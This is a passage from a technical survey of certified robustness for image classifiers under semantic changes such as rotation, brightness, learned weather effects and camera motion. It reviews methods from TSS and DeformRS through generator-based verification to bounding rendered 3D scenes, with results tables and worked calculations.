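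The table shows results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The last column is the accuracy of an ordinary network under the stronger of two attacks that adapt to it.

| Change | Certified by TSS | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
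| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30° and brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 21.2% |

The certificates for brightness and contrast changes are worth having. TSS proves that its classifier labels most images correctly under changes that severely reduce an ordinary network's accuracy.

The 30.4% for rotation was the first substantial certificate for ImageNet against an attacker who can choose any angle in the range, but the certified classifier is much less accurate on unaltered photographs. Its pixel noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, or half the full brightness range, lowers that accuracy from 74.4% to 46.2%. Halving the noise raises the accuracy to 55.6% but cuts the certified share to 9.8%, and doubling it lowers both. The ordinary network still got 37% of the images right under attack, and with only one angle to search, the attacks probably came close to the worst case. Someone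 worried only about rotation might therefore reasonably prefer the ordinary network. The certified classifier does better once the attacker can also change the brightness.

Certification took about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Fischer and colleagues objected that TSS needs the unaltered image, which a defender won't have. TSS does need it to compute a certificate, so incoming images can't be certified and the 30.4% measures performance on a test set. The published version can still classify any incoming image by adding pixel noise to copies of it and taking a vote over the predictions.

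### DeformRS and free pixel displacements

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformation as a displacement field, which lists how far each pixel moves horizontally and vertically. For a rotation, one angle determines the field. DeformRS adds random noise to the angle, computes the field, and then blends the pixels once. The attacker's angle and the random angle add up before any blending, so there is no blending error to bound.

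For rotation, DeformRS draws the noise uniformly between −λ and λ. Shifting the centre of this range by θ lowers the correct label's probability p by at most |θ|/(2λ) and raises the runner-up's probability q by at most the same amount, so the prediction stays the same as long as |θ| < λ(p − q).

The method certified 39% of ImageNet photographs for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images. But it assumes that the defender can add noise before blending, which is impossible if the file arrives already rotated. Alfarra and colleagues therefore say their results are "not directly comparable" with those of DeepG, Fischer's group or TSS. Their guarantee would be better suited to a camera that turns by a small random angle before each shot than to a website that accepts uploads.

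DeformRS also certifies free fields, in which the attacker moves every pixel separately. On a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker controls 2,048 numbers instead of one, and can bend a single line or turn a small patch without moving the rest. A certificate for free fields covers any small enough displacement, including these changes, rotations and shifts.

The sizes that DeformRS can certify are tiny, however. It measures a field by squaring all the displacements, adding them up and taking the root, and it certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images for fields of size 2. Shifting the whole image by t pixels gives a field of size 32t, so the certificate covers a shift of one sixteenth of a pixel. When the attacker could choose only the two numbers of a shift, DeformRS certified 88.8% of images for shifts of up to five pixels. (Alfarra and colleagues give the size of a two-pixel shift as √(2MN) for an M by N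 image, about 45 here. The correct value seems to be 64, which makes their point even stronger.)

Between these extremes, DeformRS tested smooth, ripple-like distortions described by eight numbers. It certified about 80% of CIFAR-10 images within a radius of 0.2. That radius is hard to picture, so the paper shows sample images.

### Results since 2022

Later work mostly extended the range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) pointed out that the methods of Fischer's group and TSS were limited to simple changes, and proposed a more general form of smoothing. *General Lipschitz* (2023), by Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, certified combinations of resolvable changes such as blur, shifts and gamma correction, a nonlinear change of brightness. For systems that detect vehicles using several sensors, *COMMIT* (2024) used a grid and bounded the error between its points. The parameters are the vehicle's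 angle and distance, so the attacker changes the scene and not just a finished picture.

TSS's 30.4% may still be the best certified result for attacker-chosen rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the state of the art for large networks and notes that most formal verifiers work only on models much smaller than those used in practice.

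Researchers have also replaced the formula with other generators, and smoothed over latent codes or camera motion. The vote works with any generator that can produce samples, but a certificate must account for how the attacker's change combines with the defender's. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), for example, classifies a radar image by voting over artificial views of the same object. It reports higher accuracy than pixel-noise smoothing under a range of attacks, but these tests don't guarantee its predictions against other attacks.

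## 2020 to 2026: generators learned from data

DeepG, TSS and the methods that followed them all need a formula for the change they certify, and nobody has one for snow. Snow covers the road, collects along the top of a sign, dims the light and puts flakes in front of the camera, and all of these effects depend on what is in the picture. Real fog is nearly as hard to describe with a formula, and a change of facial expression is harder. From 2020, researchers trained networks on examples of such changes and then tried to certify classifiers against everything those networks could produce.

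### Learning a change from pairs of photographs

The generator that Wong and Kolter trained in 2020 is a conditional variational autoencoder. It learns from pairs, each consisting of an ordinary photograph x and a changed photograph x̃ of the same scene. In outline, training works like this:

1. An encoder network takes both photographs and compresses the difference between them into a latent code.
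2. A decoder network G takes x and the code and produces an image, which should match x̃.
3. A prior network takes x alone. For each number in the code it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which together describe the codes to expect for this photograph.
4. The training program adjusts all three networks to reduce a loss with two parts: the mismatch between the decoder's image and x̃, and the mismatch between the encoder's codes and the prior's expectations.

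After training, the encoder has no further role. The attacker chooses a list of numbers z, and the image set is

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Because σ(x) multiplies z, the radius δ counts standard deviations, not degrees or centimetres of snow. Wu and colleagues point out that the same δ can therefore allow different amounts of change for different photographs and generators. Setting z to zero gives an average version of the change rather than the original photograph, so the set is centred on a typical snowy picture.

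Wong and Kolter proved that such a set can come close to the real changes. As Wu and colleagues summarise the result, it assumes a low loss over all the pairs that the source could supply, not just over the training pairs. With high probability, each real pair (x, x̃) then has a code z for which

‖z‖ ≤ α and ‖G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) − x̃‖ ≤ β.

The constants α and β depend on the loss, and both are small if training has gone well.

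If a verifier certifies every code up to a radius of at least α, then the real snowy photograph x̃ is within β of a generated image that the classifier gets right. The classifier could still get x̃ wrong, because its prediction could change between the generated image and the real one. Ruling this out would take a further certificate for a pixel norm-ball of radius β around every generated image, which the property that Wu and colleagues verify doesn't include.

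The condition on the loss is also hard to check because nobody has all the pairs, and Wu and colleagues concede that it may not hold in practice. "With high probability" refers to pairs from the same source as the training data, so an attacker could wait for a rare storm that the generator reproduces badly. The result guarantees that S(x) includes images close to the real ones, but S(x) may also contain images that no weather would produce. These extra images make the classifier harder to certify, but they don't make a certificate false.

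### One network from latent code to label

For a fixed photograph, μ(x) and σ(x) are just lists of numbers, so the expression μ(x) + zσ(x) is a linear layer with z as its input. The decoder comes next, followed by the classifier F. The verifier analyses the whole chain,

F(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))), for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ,

as one network, as it did with Semantify-NN's extra layers for hue. The decoder makes the network deeper, and the bounds pick up slack there before they even reach the classifier.

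Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, showed why ordinary bounds do badly on a decoder followed by a classifier. They wanted to prove that a network that detects baldness gives the same answer as a person's head turns. They encoded a portrait and its mirror image as two latent codes, and the decoder turned the points on the line between the codes into views of the head at intermediate angles. The pixel-by-pixel average of two such views is a double exposure rather than a normal face. Any convex set that contains both views must also contain this average, just as a rotation verifier has to include the mixture of two 3s that looks like an 8.

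Mirman and colleagues avoided this by following the line itself. In a network that only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values by zero, a straight segment of inputs turns into a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever some unit switches on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur had used this in 2019 to verify classifiers exactly. But a generator has to produce many different images from one line, so its chain has many more bends, and the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman's program, ApproxLine, keeps the long segments and encloses groups of short neighbouring ones in boxes.

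In the worked example, a picture has just two values. The decoder turns the line of codes into a chain of four segments through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The first three segments each contain 20% of the codes, and the last contains 40%. The classifier's next layer replaces negative values with zero, which splits two of the segments in half, making six in total. ApproxLine encloses the first five in a box, with the first value between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The final layer gives every point in the box the correct label but mislabels at least one point on the remaining segment. The box holds 60% of the codes, so the classifier is right for at least 60% of them.

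This lower limit is certain because the program accounts for every code on the line rather than sampling. But an attacker can pick a code from the other 40%, so only a limit of 100% gives a certificate in the sense used so far. ApproxLine could handle networks with nearly 100,000 units, far more than exact methods could.

### Latent directions that change one thing

A line between two latent codes may not contain the images the analyst intends. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) lists several problems with such lines. The analyst needs an image for each end, such as the same dog standing and lying down. Other features can change along the line, so that a face changes gender as it turns. The line between an image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may also pass through one rotated by 90 degrees.

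GCert looks for latent directions that change one feature at a time. It starts from the generator's Jacobian J, a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the latent code changes. A small step Δz changes the image by about JΔz, and the squared length of this change is ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz. GCert separates JᵀJ into a simpler matrix, which accounts for the visible changes, and a remainder that it treats as noise. It then uses singular value decomposition to extract perpendicular directions from the simpler matrix. For a generator of high-resolution portraits, about 35 directions had a visible effect. To open the eyes without moving the mouth, GCert takes a direction that affects the eyes and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

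Right angles keep the latent coordinates separate, but they don't guarantee that each direction matches a single feature a person would name. The Jacobian also describes the generator at only one code, while the certified segment extends beyond it.

The image should also change gradually along the direction. To encourage this, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an added penalty. The program picks two codes z₀ and z₁ at random, takes a third code a fraction λ of the way between them, and tries to reduce

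‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀))‖.

(The paper prints a minus sign before the G(z₀) term, apparently by mistake.) The penalty discourages sudden jumps, but it also pulls the middle image towards a double exposure of the two end images, which Mirman and colleagues wanted to avoid. The original training objective still applies and should push the image back towards realism.

The parameter set is then a segment along one direction. For a network with L layers of N units each, Yuan and colleagues estimate that exact verification takes roughly (N²)ᴸ steps over a segment, compared with (2ᴺ)ᴸ over a general region of inputs. However, covering an attacker who could change the expression and the lighting together would require verifying a region.

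Yuan and colleagues say that the segment contains every image with the intended change, such as all rotations up to 30 degrees, and no others. Their proof assumes that the retraining worked. For each geometric change, they checked this by drawing 100 pairs of images and 100 codes between each pair, and all 10,000 generated images stayed within the expected range of angles, sizes or positions. This is good evidence, but like the test of 3,000 random angles, it could miss exceptions between the samples. A digit generated at 12 degrees may also differ in some pixels from one that a program has rotated by 12 degrees. They report that their description of the images is about 60% tighter than the best earlier one. A tighter set isn't necessarily better, though, because DeepG's lines enclose all the truly rotated images and some extra ones, while GCert describes the images that its generator makes.

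For weather, GCert uses a different type of generator, CycleGAN. Unlike Wong and Kolter's method, CycleGAN doesn't need photographs of the same scene in both conditions, so it can train on sunny scenes from some streets and rainy scenes from others. One network turns sunny pictures into rainy ones, another turns them back, and training penalises any difference between the original and the restored picture. However, the result for any particular street is harder to check, because there is no rainy photograph of it to compare with.

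GCert can't certify a change that is absent from its generator's training data, such as open eyes when every face in the data has them closed. Yuan and colleagues exclude this threat and advise users to retrain the generator with pictures that show the change.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) tried to reduce the computation needed to verify a network through a decoder. They add an invertible encoding head to the network under test, which lets a verifier handle sets of latent codes with little computation spent on reconstructing images.

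### Sigmoids and false counterexamples

Most image generators end with an S-shaped function that squeezes each pixel into the range between black and white. A common choice is the sigmoid,

ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

For exact results, GCert replaces the generator's sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function. Wu and colleagues wanted to verify generators as usually built, with one sigmoid per output value, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

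Venus could be exact because a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has only two cases, both linear. A sigmoid can't be split into a finite number of linear cases. Earlier verifiers enclosed its curve between two straight lines and checked the property for every point between them. If the check failed, they often had nothing more to try. The property might really be false, or the failure might depend on a point between the lines but off the curve, which the network can never produce.

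Wu and colleagues' method uses such false counterexamples to decide where to be more precise:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines and give the problem to a verifier, in their case one called Marabou.
2. If Marabou finds a proof, stop. The real network lies inside the enclosure, so the proof holds for it too.
3. If Marabou finds a counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true value of the curve. If they all match, the classifier really does fail.
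4. If some don't match, add a line with one bend to each of these sigmoids, or to some of them, so that the false value falls outside the enclosure. Then return to Marabou.

Suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between 0 and 4. The curve runs from 0.5 to 0.982, and the straight line between these ends is a valid lower limit. At v = 2 the line is at 0.741 and the curve at 0.881, so a counterexample could have an output of 0.75 there. The refinement replaces the line with two straight segments that connect the ends to the curve at v = 2. This excludes 0.75 and also tightens the limit at nearby inputs. At v = 1, the gap below the curve shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04.

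Each bend adds a case for Marabou to check, so the program adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Wu and colleagues also tried bounding every sigmoid tightly from the start, using lines with many bends, but this was much slower. Evidently, most of the 784 sigmoids don't need such precision for any given proof.

For one pair of networks on MNIST shear, the average certified radius was 0.104 with bound propagation alone, 0.139 when Marabou also worked through the cases of the other units, and 0.157 with refinement. Across ten combinations of generator and classifier, refinement increased the radius modestly, by about 5% to 13% over Marabou without it, and took between two and eighteen times as long on these slightly larger sets. It helped more on some pixel problems in which the classifier itself consists of sigmoids. For one such network, it raised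 the number of certified images from 57 to 96.

### Ten kinds of change

Wu and colleagues then trained a generator for each of ten changes and gave the verifier 20 minutes per image. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the verifier certified for classifiers with ordinary training.

| Images | Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
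| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For shear, doubling the radius reduced the number from 76 to 4. The table does not show that rotation is more dangerous than blur, because each generator has its own latent scale. A radius of 0.2 could mean a barely visible blur but an obvious rotation.

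The certified radii are small even relative to the spread of the latent codes. With one latent dimension, only about 8% of codes drawn from the prior network's distribution lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean. With five, about three codes in a million are that close in every dimension. The certificates at radius 0.1 therefore cover slight variations on an average shear and probably leave out most of the sheared digits that the generator would normally produce. They are also unlikely to reach the radius α at which Wong and Kolter's result includes the real images.

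A program created all of these changes, including the fog, by altering the original images, although Wu and colleagues describe them as real-world distribution shifts. Nine of the ten are geometric changes or simple filters of the kind that DeepG, Semantify-NN or TSS can handle with a formula. The tests show that the method can verify learned generators, but not how it performs in real weather.

### Training for the right change

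The same researchers compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier. Besides ordinary training, they used invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label equally well under different conditions, and adversarial training against pixel noise. Only the fourth method, model-based dataset augmentation, prepares the classifier for shear. It uses a learned model of shear to create more training images. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the unaltered test set and on generated sheared digits, followed by the share of 500 correctly classified images that the verifier certified.

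| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, sheared | Certified, radius 0.05 | Certified, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial, pixel noise | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Augmentation with shear | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training on shear lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and gave the best result in every other column. At radius 0.1 it reached 86.6%, against 73.8% for adversarial training on pixel noise. Pixel training still helped, as it had for DeepG. It beat ordinary training by 11 points, so resistance to noise carries over to shear to some extent.

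Accuracy on sheared digits predicted certification poorly. Invariant risk minimization and pixel training were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but at radius 0.1 the verifier certified half as many images for the first as for the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that the invariant classifier is much less robust and that testing would have missed this. Another possible explanation is that invariant training produces networks that are harder to analyse, since the verifier may run out of time on an image even if the network is robust on it.

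The percentages are probably less precise than they look. The figure for ordinary training is 62.4% here and 76% in the earlier test, although the radius and network designs are the same. Each certificate in the training comparison apparently had to rule out only one wrong label, which should have made the 62.4% figure higher. The choice of images may explain the difference.

### Deciding which network is at fault

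Wu and colleagues accept that a proof is only as reliable as the generator, but argue that a failed proof can still be useful. The verifier returns a latent code, which the decoder turns into an image that a person can inspect. If the image shows a legible slanted 7 and the classifier labels it a 1, the classifier is at fault. If it shows a smudge, the generator is at fault, and the code indicates where it needs more training data. Engineers fix whichever network is at fault and run the verifier again. Wu and colleagues compare this with industrial verification, where teams keep revising the specification as they learn what the product has to do.

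Inspecting counterexamples can reveal images that the generator should not have produced, but it doesn't show what the generator has missed. If the training photographs contain only light snow, the verifier may prove the classifier robust, and a successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect. Wu and colleagues say that the generator still describes a large class of inputs on which the classifier is safe. That is true, but an engineer still wouldn't know whether that class includes heavy snow. Wu and colleagues also suggest checking the changes that the generator has learned, which would involve comparing its pictures with new photographs as well as inspecting counterexamples.

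The other limitation they acknowledge is that their classifiers were smaller than ResNet or DenseNet, the standard networks in much of the earlier work on attacks.

### Voting over codes and concepts

Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing, adding the noise to the latent code. Successive changes to a code add exactly, so the interpolation error that complicated rotation does not arise, and the usual formula gives a certified radius in the latent space.

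However, the vote needs the latent code, and a camera provides only an image. A defender would have to find a code that could have produced the image, and such a code may not exist. The method is therefore better suited to comparing classifiers on generated images than to protecting a deployed classifier.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to choose a label. Earlier studies had disagreed on whether this makes a classifier more or less robust. The comparison used two datasets, one with 200 species of birds and the other with ten everyday categories.

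Their generator also contains a layer of concepts, so the attacker has two options. They can move the latent code by a small distance, or they can switch concepts on and off inside the generator, which then draws a bird with a different wing. Switches have no small distances, so the certificate counts how many the attacker may flip. The program flips each concept at random with probability ρ and takes a vote. With ρ = 0.1, one deliberate flip changes the probability of any combination of concepts by a factor of at most 9, because a flip has probability 0.1 and no flip has probability 0.9. If wrong labels together receive less than 1/18 of the vote, one flip can't raise their share to a half, and the winner stays the same. For two flips the limit is 1/162. (The paper uses a tighter version of this argument.)

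The concept-based classifier was not generally more robust than the ordinary one. For birds, the ordinary classifier mostly had larger certified radii in the latent space, and the concept-based one did no better against flipped concepts. Under direct attack, the concept-based classifier was more robust to changes in the latent code but less robust to changes in the concepts. Zhang and colleagues argue that this may explain why earlier work disagreed, because whether concepts help depends on what the attacker controls.

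For the ten everyday categories, both classifiers kept their labels on every image and had nearly identical latent radii. The radii are probably so similar because of the sample size. With 1,000 votes per image and the paper's confidence level, the radius can't exceed about 2.5 times the noise's standard deviation even if every vote agrees, so two very stable classifiers will both be near that limit. The test is also easier than it sounds, because it includes only generated images on which the two classifiers already agreed and counts their shared answer as correct. Zhang and colleagues caution that results may differ for real photographs and that their evaluation does not replace tests against pixel noise.

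### Generator problems in the 2026 competition

Learned generators appear regularly in the annual verification competition, but in a small share of its problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 sets of problems in the regular track, the main part of the contest. Three of the sets include a learned generator, and together they contain 153 of the track's 3,373 problems.

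| Problem set | What receives the generated image | Numbers that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | A network that estimates the distance to a vehicle | 5 | 21 |
| Distribution shift | A classifier for MNIST digits | 8 | 72 |
| LinearizeNN | A controller that steers a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 60 |

The distribution-shift problems come from Wu and colleagues' work on shear. The network has 792 inputs, 784 of which are the pixels of the original digit and stay fixed. The organisers allow six hours for all 72 problems, an average of five minutes each, which is a quarter of what Wu and colleagues allowed.

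The cGAN set, which its proposers revised for 2026, has much larger networks, with up to 68 million parameters. Some are vision transformers, a newer design than the networks in most verification research. The pictures are still only 32 or 64 pixels wide. In each problem, the verifier has to show that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator as input. The estimate comes from the discriminator, which was trained alongside the generator by judging its pictures. A proof therefore establishes that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be wrong about how far away the vehicle in the picture appears to be.

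At least eleven of the thirteen competing programs entered each of the three sets, so these problems are no longer a speciality of one or two groups. One entrant, SobolBox, tests evenly spread samples, searches further where the results are most extreme, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". Such a search can be quite thorough with only four to eight numbers to vary, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can penalise a false report only if another program produces a valid counterexample.

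## 2022 to 2026: moving cameras and reconstructed 3D scenes

A camera's pose has physical units, unlike the radius of a latent certificate. Three numbers give its position in metres and three give its orientation in degrees, so an engineer can compare a certified range with how far a camera mount bends or an aircraft drifts. The hard part is the generator, which must produce the image the camera would see from every pose in the range.

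### Depth and hidden surfaces

In the pinhole model of a camera, a point that lies Z metres ahead and X metres to the right appears

u = fX/Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Moving the camera t metres to the side shifts the point by ft/Z pixels. With f = 500 and a movement of 10 cm, a sign five metres away shifts by ten pixels, while a building 50 metres away shifts by one. The formulas in DeepG and TSS move a pixel according to its place in the photograph, and a photograph records neither the distance to each object nor what is behind it.

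Rotating the camera in place is simpler because each point's movement in the image depends only on its direction from the camera, not its distance, and objects hidden behind others stay hidden.

When the camera changes position, a pixel at the edge of a red sign can jump from red to the grey of the building behind it. DeepG and TSS both relied on a limit on how fast the image changes, and no such limit exists at a jump. A verifier can assume that nothing passes in front of anything else, or it can allow both colours at such a pixel, which loosens the bounds.

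### Voting over camera poses

Hanjiang Hu and colleagues extended randomized smoothing to camera motion in 2022. According to *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), they produced the first certificates for small changes in all six numbers of a camera pose. Their method takes a vote among the network's predictions on images from random poses near the original. Photographs from all those poses aren't available, so the method needs a dense point cloud, a large set of 3D points from which a program can produce the missing views.

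Their second method, from 2023, divides the range of poses into small pieces and adds the random noise to the pixels instead, much as TSS did with its grid of angles. This takes less computation but still needs the point cloud, so someone must have scanned the place beforehand. That is more realistic for a runway than for every road a car might take. Ji and colleagues, who propose a competing method, add that both methods certify only small movements.

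### A flat sign from another angle

A flat surface avoids both difficulties, because no part of it can hide another and a short formula gives the depth of every point. For each pixel (u, v) of the new image, the homography gives the matching place in the old photograph:

u₀ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉),

with a similar fraction for v₀. The numbers h₁ to h₉ follow from the camera's movement and the position of the surface. The denominator accounts for depth, and makes the far edge of a sign look shorter than the near one. For the rotations and shears that DeepG covers, it is always 1.

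*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses this formula to compute certificates. Jean-Guillaume Durand and Maxime Gariel of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation wrote it with Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who had developed Venus.

Suppose the camera turns to one side by an angle ψ. A pixel on the middle row that looks in a direction α degrees off the camera's axis now takes its value from the old photograph at

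u₀ = f tan(α + ψ)

pixels from the centre. (This is the paper's formula in a simpler form.) With f = 40, a pixel 10 places from the centre looks 14 degrees off the axis. After a turn of 5 degrees, it takes its value from 13.8 places out. The place moves fastest at the end of the turn, by about 0.78 pixels per degree. Neighbouring pixels differ by at most the whole range from black to white, so this pixel's value changes by at most 0.78 per degree.

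The program fits and corrects its bounds as DeepG did, but it joins two lines for each bound and checks the ends of each interval instead of the midpoint. Let J be the amount by which the lower bound rises above the pixel's true value. If J changes by at most L per degree, then between two angles a and b

J(ψ) ≤ J(a) + L(ψ − a) and J(ψ) ≤ J(b) + L(b − ψ).

Averaging the two gives a limit for the whole interval:

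J(ψ) ≤ [J(a) + J(b)]/2 + L(b − a)/2.

Suppose an interval is 0.1 degrees wide, L is 0.8 per degree, and J is 0.01 at one end and 0.03 at the other. J then can't exceed 0.06 anywhere in between. The program splits intervals until it has computed the largest J to within a small tolerance, and lowers the bound accordingly.

L has to account for the slope of the fitted lines as well as the slope of the pixel's value. According to an erratum from April 2026, the code had left out the lines' slope, which can make L too small and a certificate invalid.

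### No certified traffic signs

Durand and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three datasets, varying one parameter of the camera's pose at a time. The table shows the percentage of images that Venus certified for one network per dataset.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), 0–5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0–5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
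| Yaw (turning left or right), 0–5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement gave the best results on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under the paper's assumptions, these movements are equivalent to an ordinary rotation and a shear, which earlier methods covered. Results were much worse for pitch and yaw, which change the perspective.

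The distances need careful interpretation because the formulas for the last three rows treat the picture as lying flat on the ground in front of the camera. Under that assumption, moving the camera sideways shears the picture, as it would a road marking, whereas an upright sign facing the camera would shift across the image.

Venus ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases, so the zeros in the last column don't mean that it found 600 failures. The other 422 include both images that the network misclassified from the start and cases in which Venus found a failing image, and the paper doesn't give separate counts.

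Even a failing image may not match any camera pose, because for a given angle Venus lets each pixel vary separately between its upper and lower bounds. The tests used a tolerance of 0.01, which lets each pixel shift by about 2.5 grey levels either way and so adds a little pixel noise to every range of poses. Durand and colleagues point out that earlier work had already found these traffic-sign networks fragile under pixel noise. The zeros may therefore be due as much to noise as to camera movement. Running the network on the image from each suspect pose would help settle the question.

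Some of the other low scores come from verifying the whole range at once. The share of MNIST images certified was 76% for yaw of up to one degree, 25% for up to five degrees, and zero for up to ten. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy, and Super-DeepG's rotation results suggest it could help a lot here too.

They also trained a small classifier to decide whether a runway is visible in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Venus certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for turns of up to one degree. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels 10 cm in less than two milliseconds, so these certificates are far too narrow to support a real approach.

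### Bounding a scene made of blobs

Most scenes have depth, and Gaussian splatting can represent them as clouds of coloured blobs. In March 2025, Ji's group at the University of Illinois published a first version of its method, also titled *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025). That version computed bounds on every image a camera could see over a range of poses. The later paper extended the method to neural radiance fields and used the bounds to certify networks.

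To colour one pixel of a splat scene, a renderer takes four steps:

1. It moves every blob into the camera's coordinates, which gives each one a depth d.
2. It projects each blob onto the image as an ellipse, dividing by depth.
3. It computes each blob's effective opacity a at this pixel, which falls off along a bell curve with distance from the ellipse's centre.
4. It blends the colours c, dimming each blob by the opacity of those in front of it.

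The verifier starts with a range of poses instead of a single pose and carries linear bounds through all four steps. It uses CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, for additions, multiplications and similar operations, but steps 3 and 4 needed new techniques.

The bell curve in step 3 involves the inverse of a matrix that describes the ellipse's width and tilt. For a single number x close to a known value r, the inverse is

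1/x = (1/r)(1 + e + e² + …), where e = (r − x)/r.

Stopping the series after the e² term leaves an error of at most (1/r)|e|³/(1 − |e|). If r is 1 and x is within 20% of it, the error is at most 0.01. The verifier uses the matrix version of this series, which mostly replaces division with multiplication and addition. In one example, the bounds on the inverse were 0.70 wide, compared with 1.22 for the usual formula and 0.66 for the range found by sampling.

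Long, thin blobs still produce loose bounds. For one of them, the matrix entries varied by about 1% or less, but the bounds on one entry of the inverse ran from 37.9 to 51.9. Yangge Li and colleagues got much tighter bounds by retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs. Those bounds apply to the retrained scene, which should still be compared with the original photographs.

### Which blob is in front

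In step 4, a pixel's brightness depends on the depth order of the blobs covering it. Suppose a white blob with opacity 0.8 and a black one with opacity 0.5 cover the same pixel. With the white blob in front, the brightness is 0.8. With the black one in front, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The brightness jumps between these values when the blobs swap depth order.

Renderers usually sort the blobs by depth, but when the depths are uncertain, the sorted order no longer identifies which blob is which. Ji and colleagues give an example with two white blobs of opacity 0.8 and 0.5 at depths x and x + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. The first blob is always in front, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A verifier that keeps a separate interval for each depth has only the overlapping ranges −1 to 1 and 0 to 2, so it allows either blob in either place. It then computes a brightness between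 0.6 and 1.2, although white is only 1.

Their remedy is to compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them:

colour = Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ I(dᵢ − dⱼ)),

where I is 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Blob j dims blob i only if it is closer to the camera. For any fixed pose the result is the same as with sorting. In the example, d₁ − d₂ = x − (x + 1) = −1 for every x, so the verifier knows the order and gets exactly 0.9. If two blobs do change places within the range, the verifier can split the range where they swap.

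Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, because 100,000 blobs form ten billion ordered pairs. The program therefore works on small tiles of the image and processes the blobs in batches.

A radiance field makes this step easier because its renderer samples points along each pixel's line of sight in a fixed order. The verifier can blend from back to front, replacing the colour so far, C, with ac + (1 − a)C at each point, where a is the point's opacity and c is its colour. Each opacity is then used at only one stage of the calculation. In an example with five points, this bounded the brightness between 0.826 and 0.926. Bounding each point's visibility separately gave 0.780 to 1.029, and 10,000 random samples ranged from 0.831 to 0.922.

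### Tightness and running time

Ji and colleagues measured the average gap between the upper and lower bounds on a pixel's colour. A gap of zero means that the bounds fix the colour exactly, and a gap of 1.73 means that it could be anything from black to white. The images were 50 to 160 pixels wide.

| Scene and camera movement | Gap, splats | Gap, radiance field | Gap found by sampling | Time, splats / field |
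|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer, turn of 5.7° | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 22 / 25 min |
| Chair, turn of 5.7° | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 17 / 20 min |
| Pine trees, 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 4 / 5 min |
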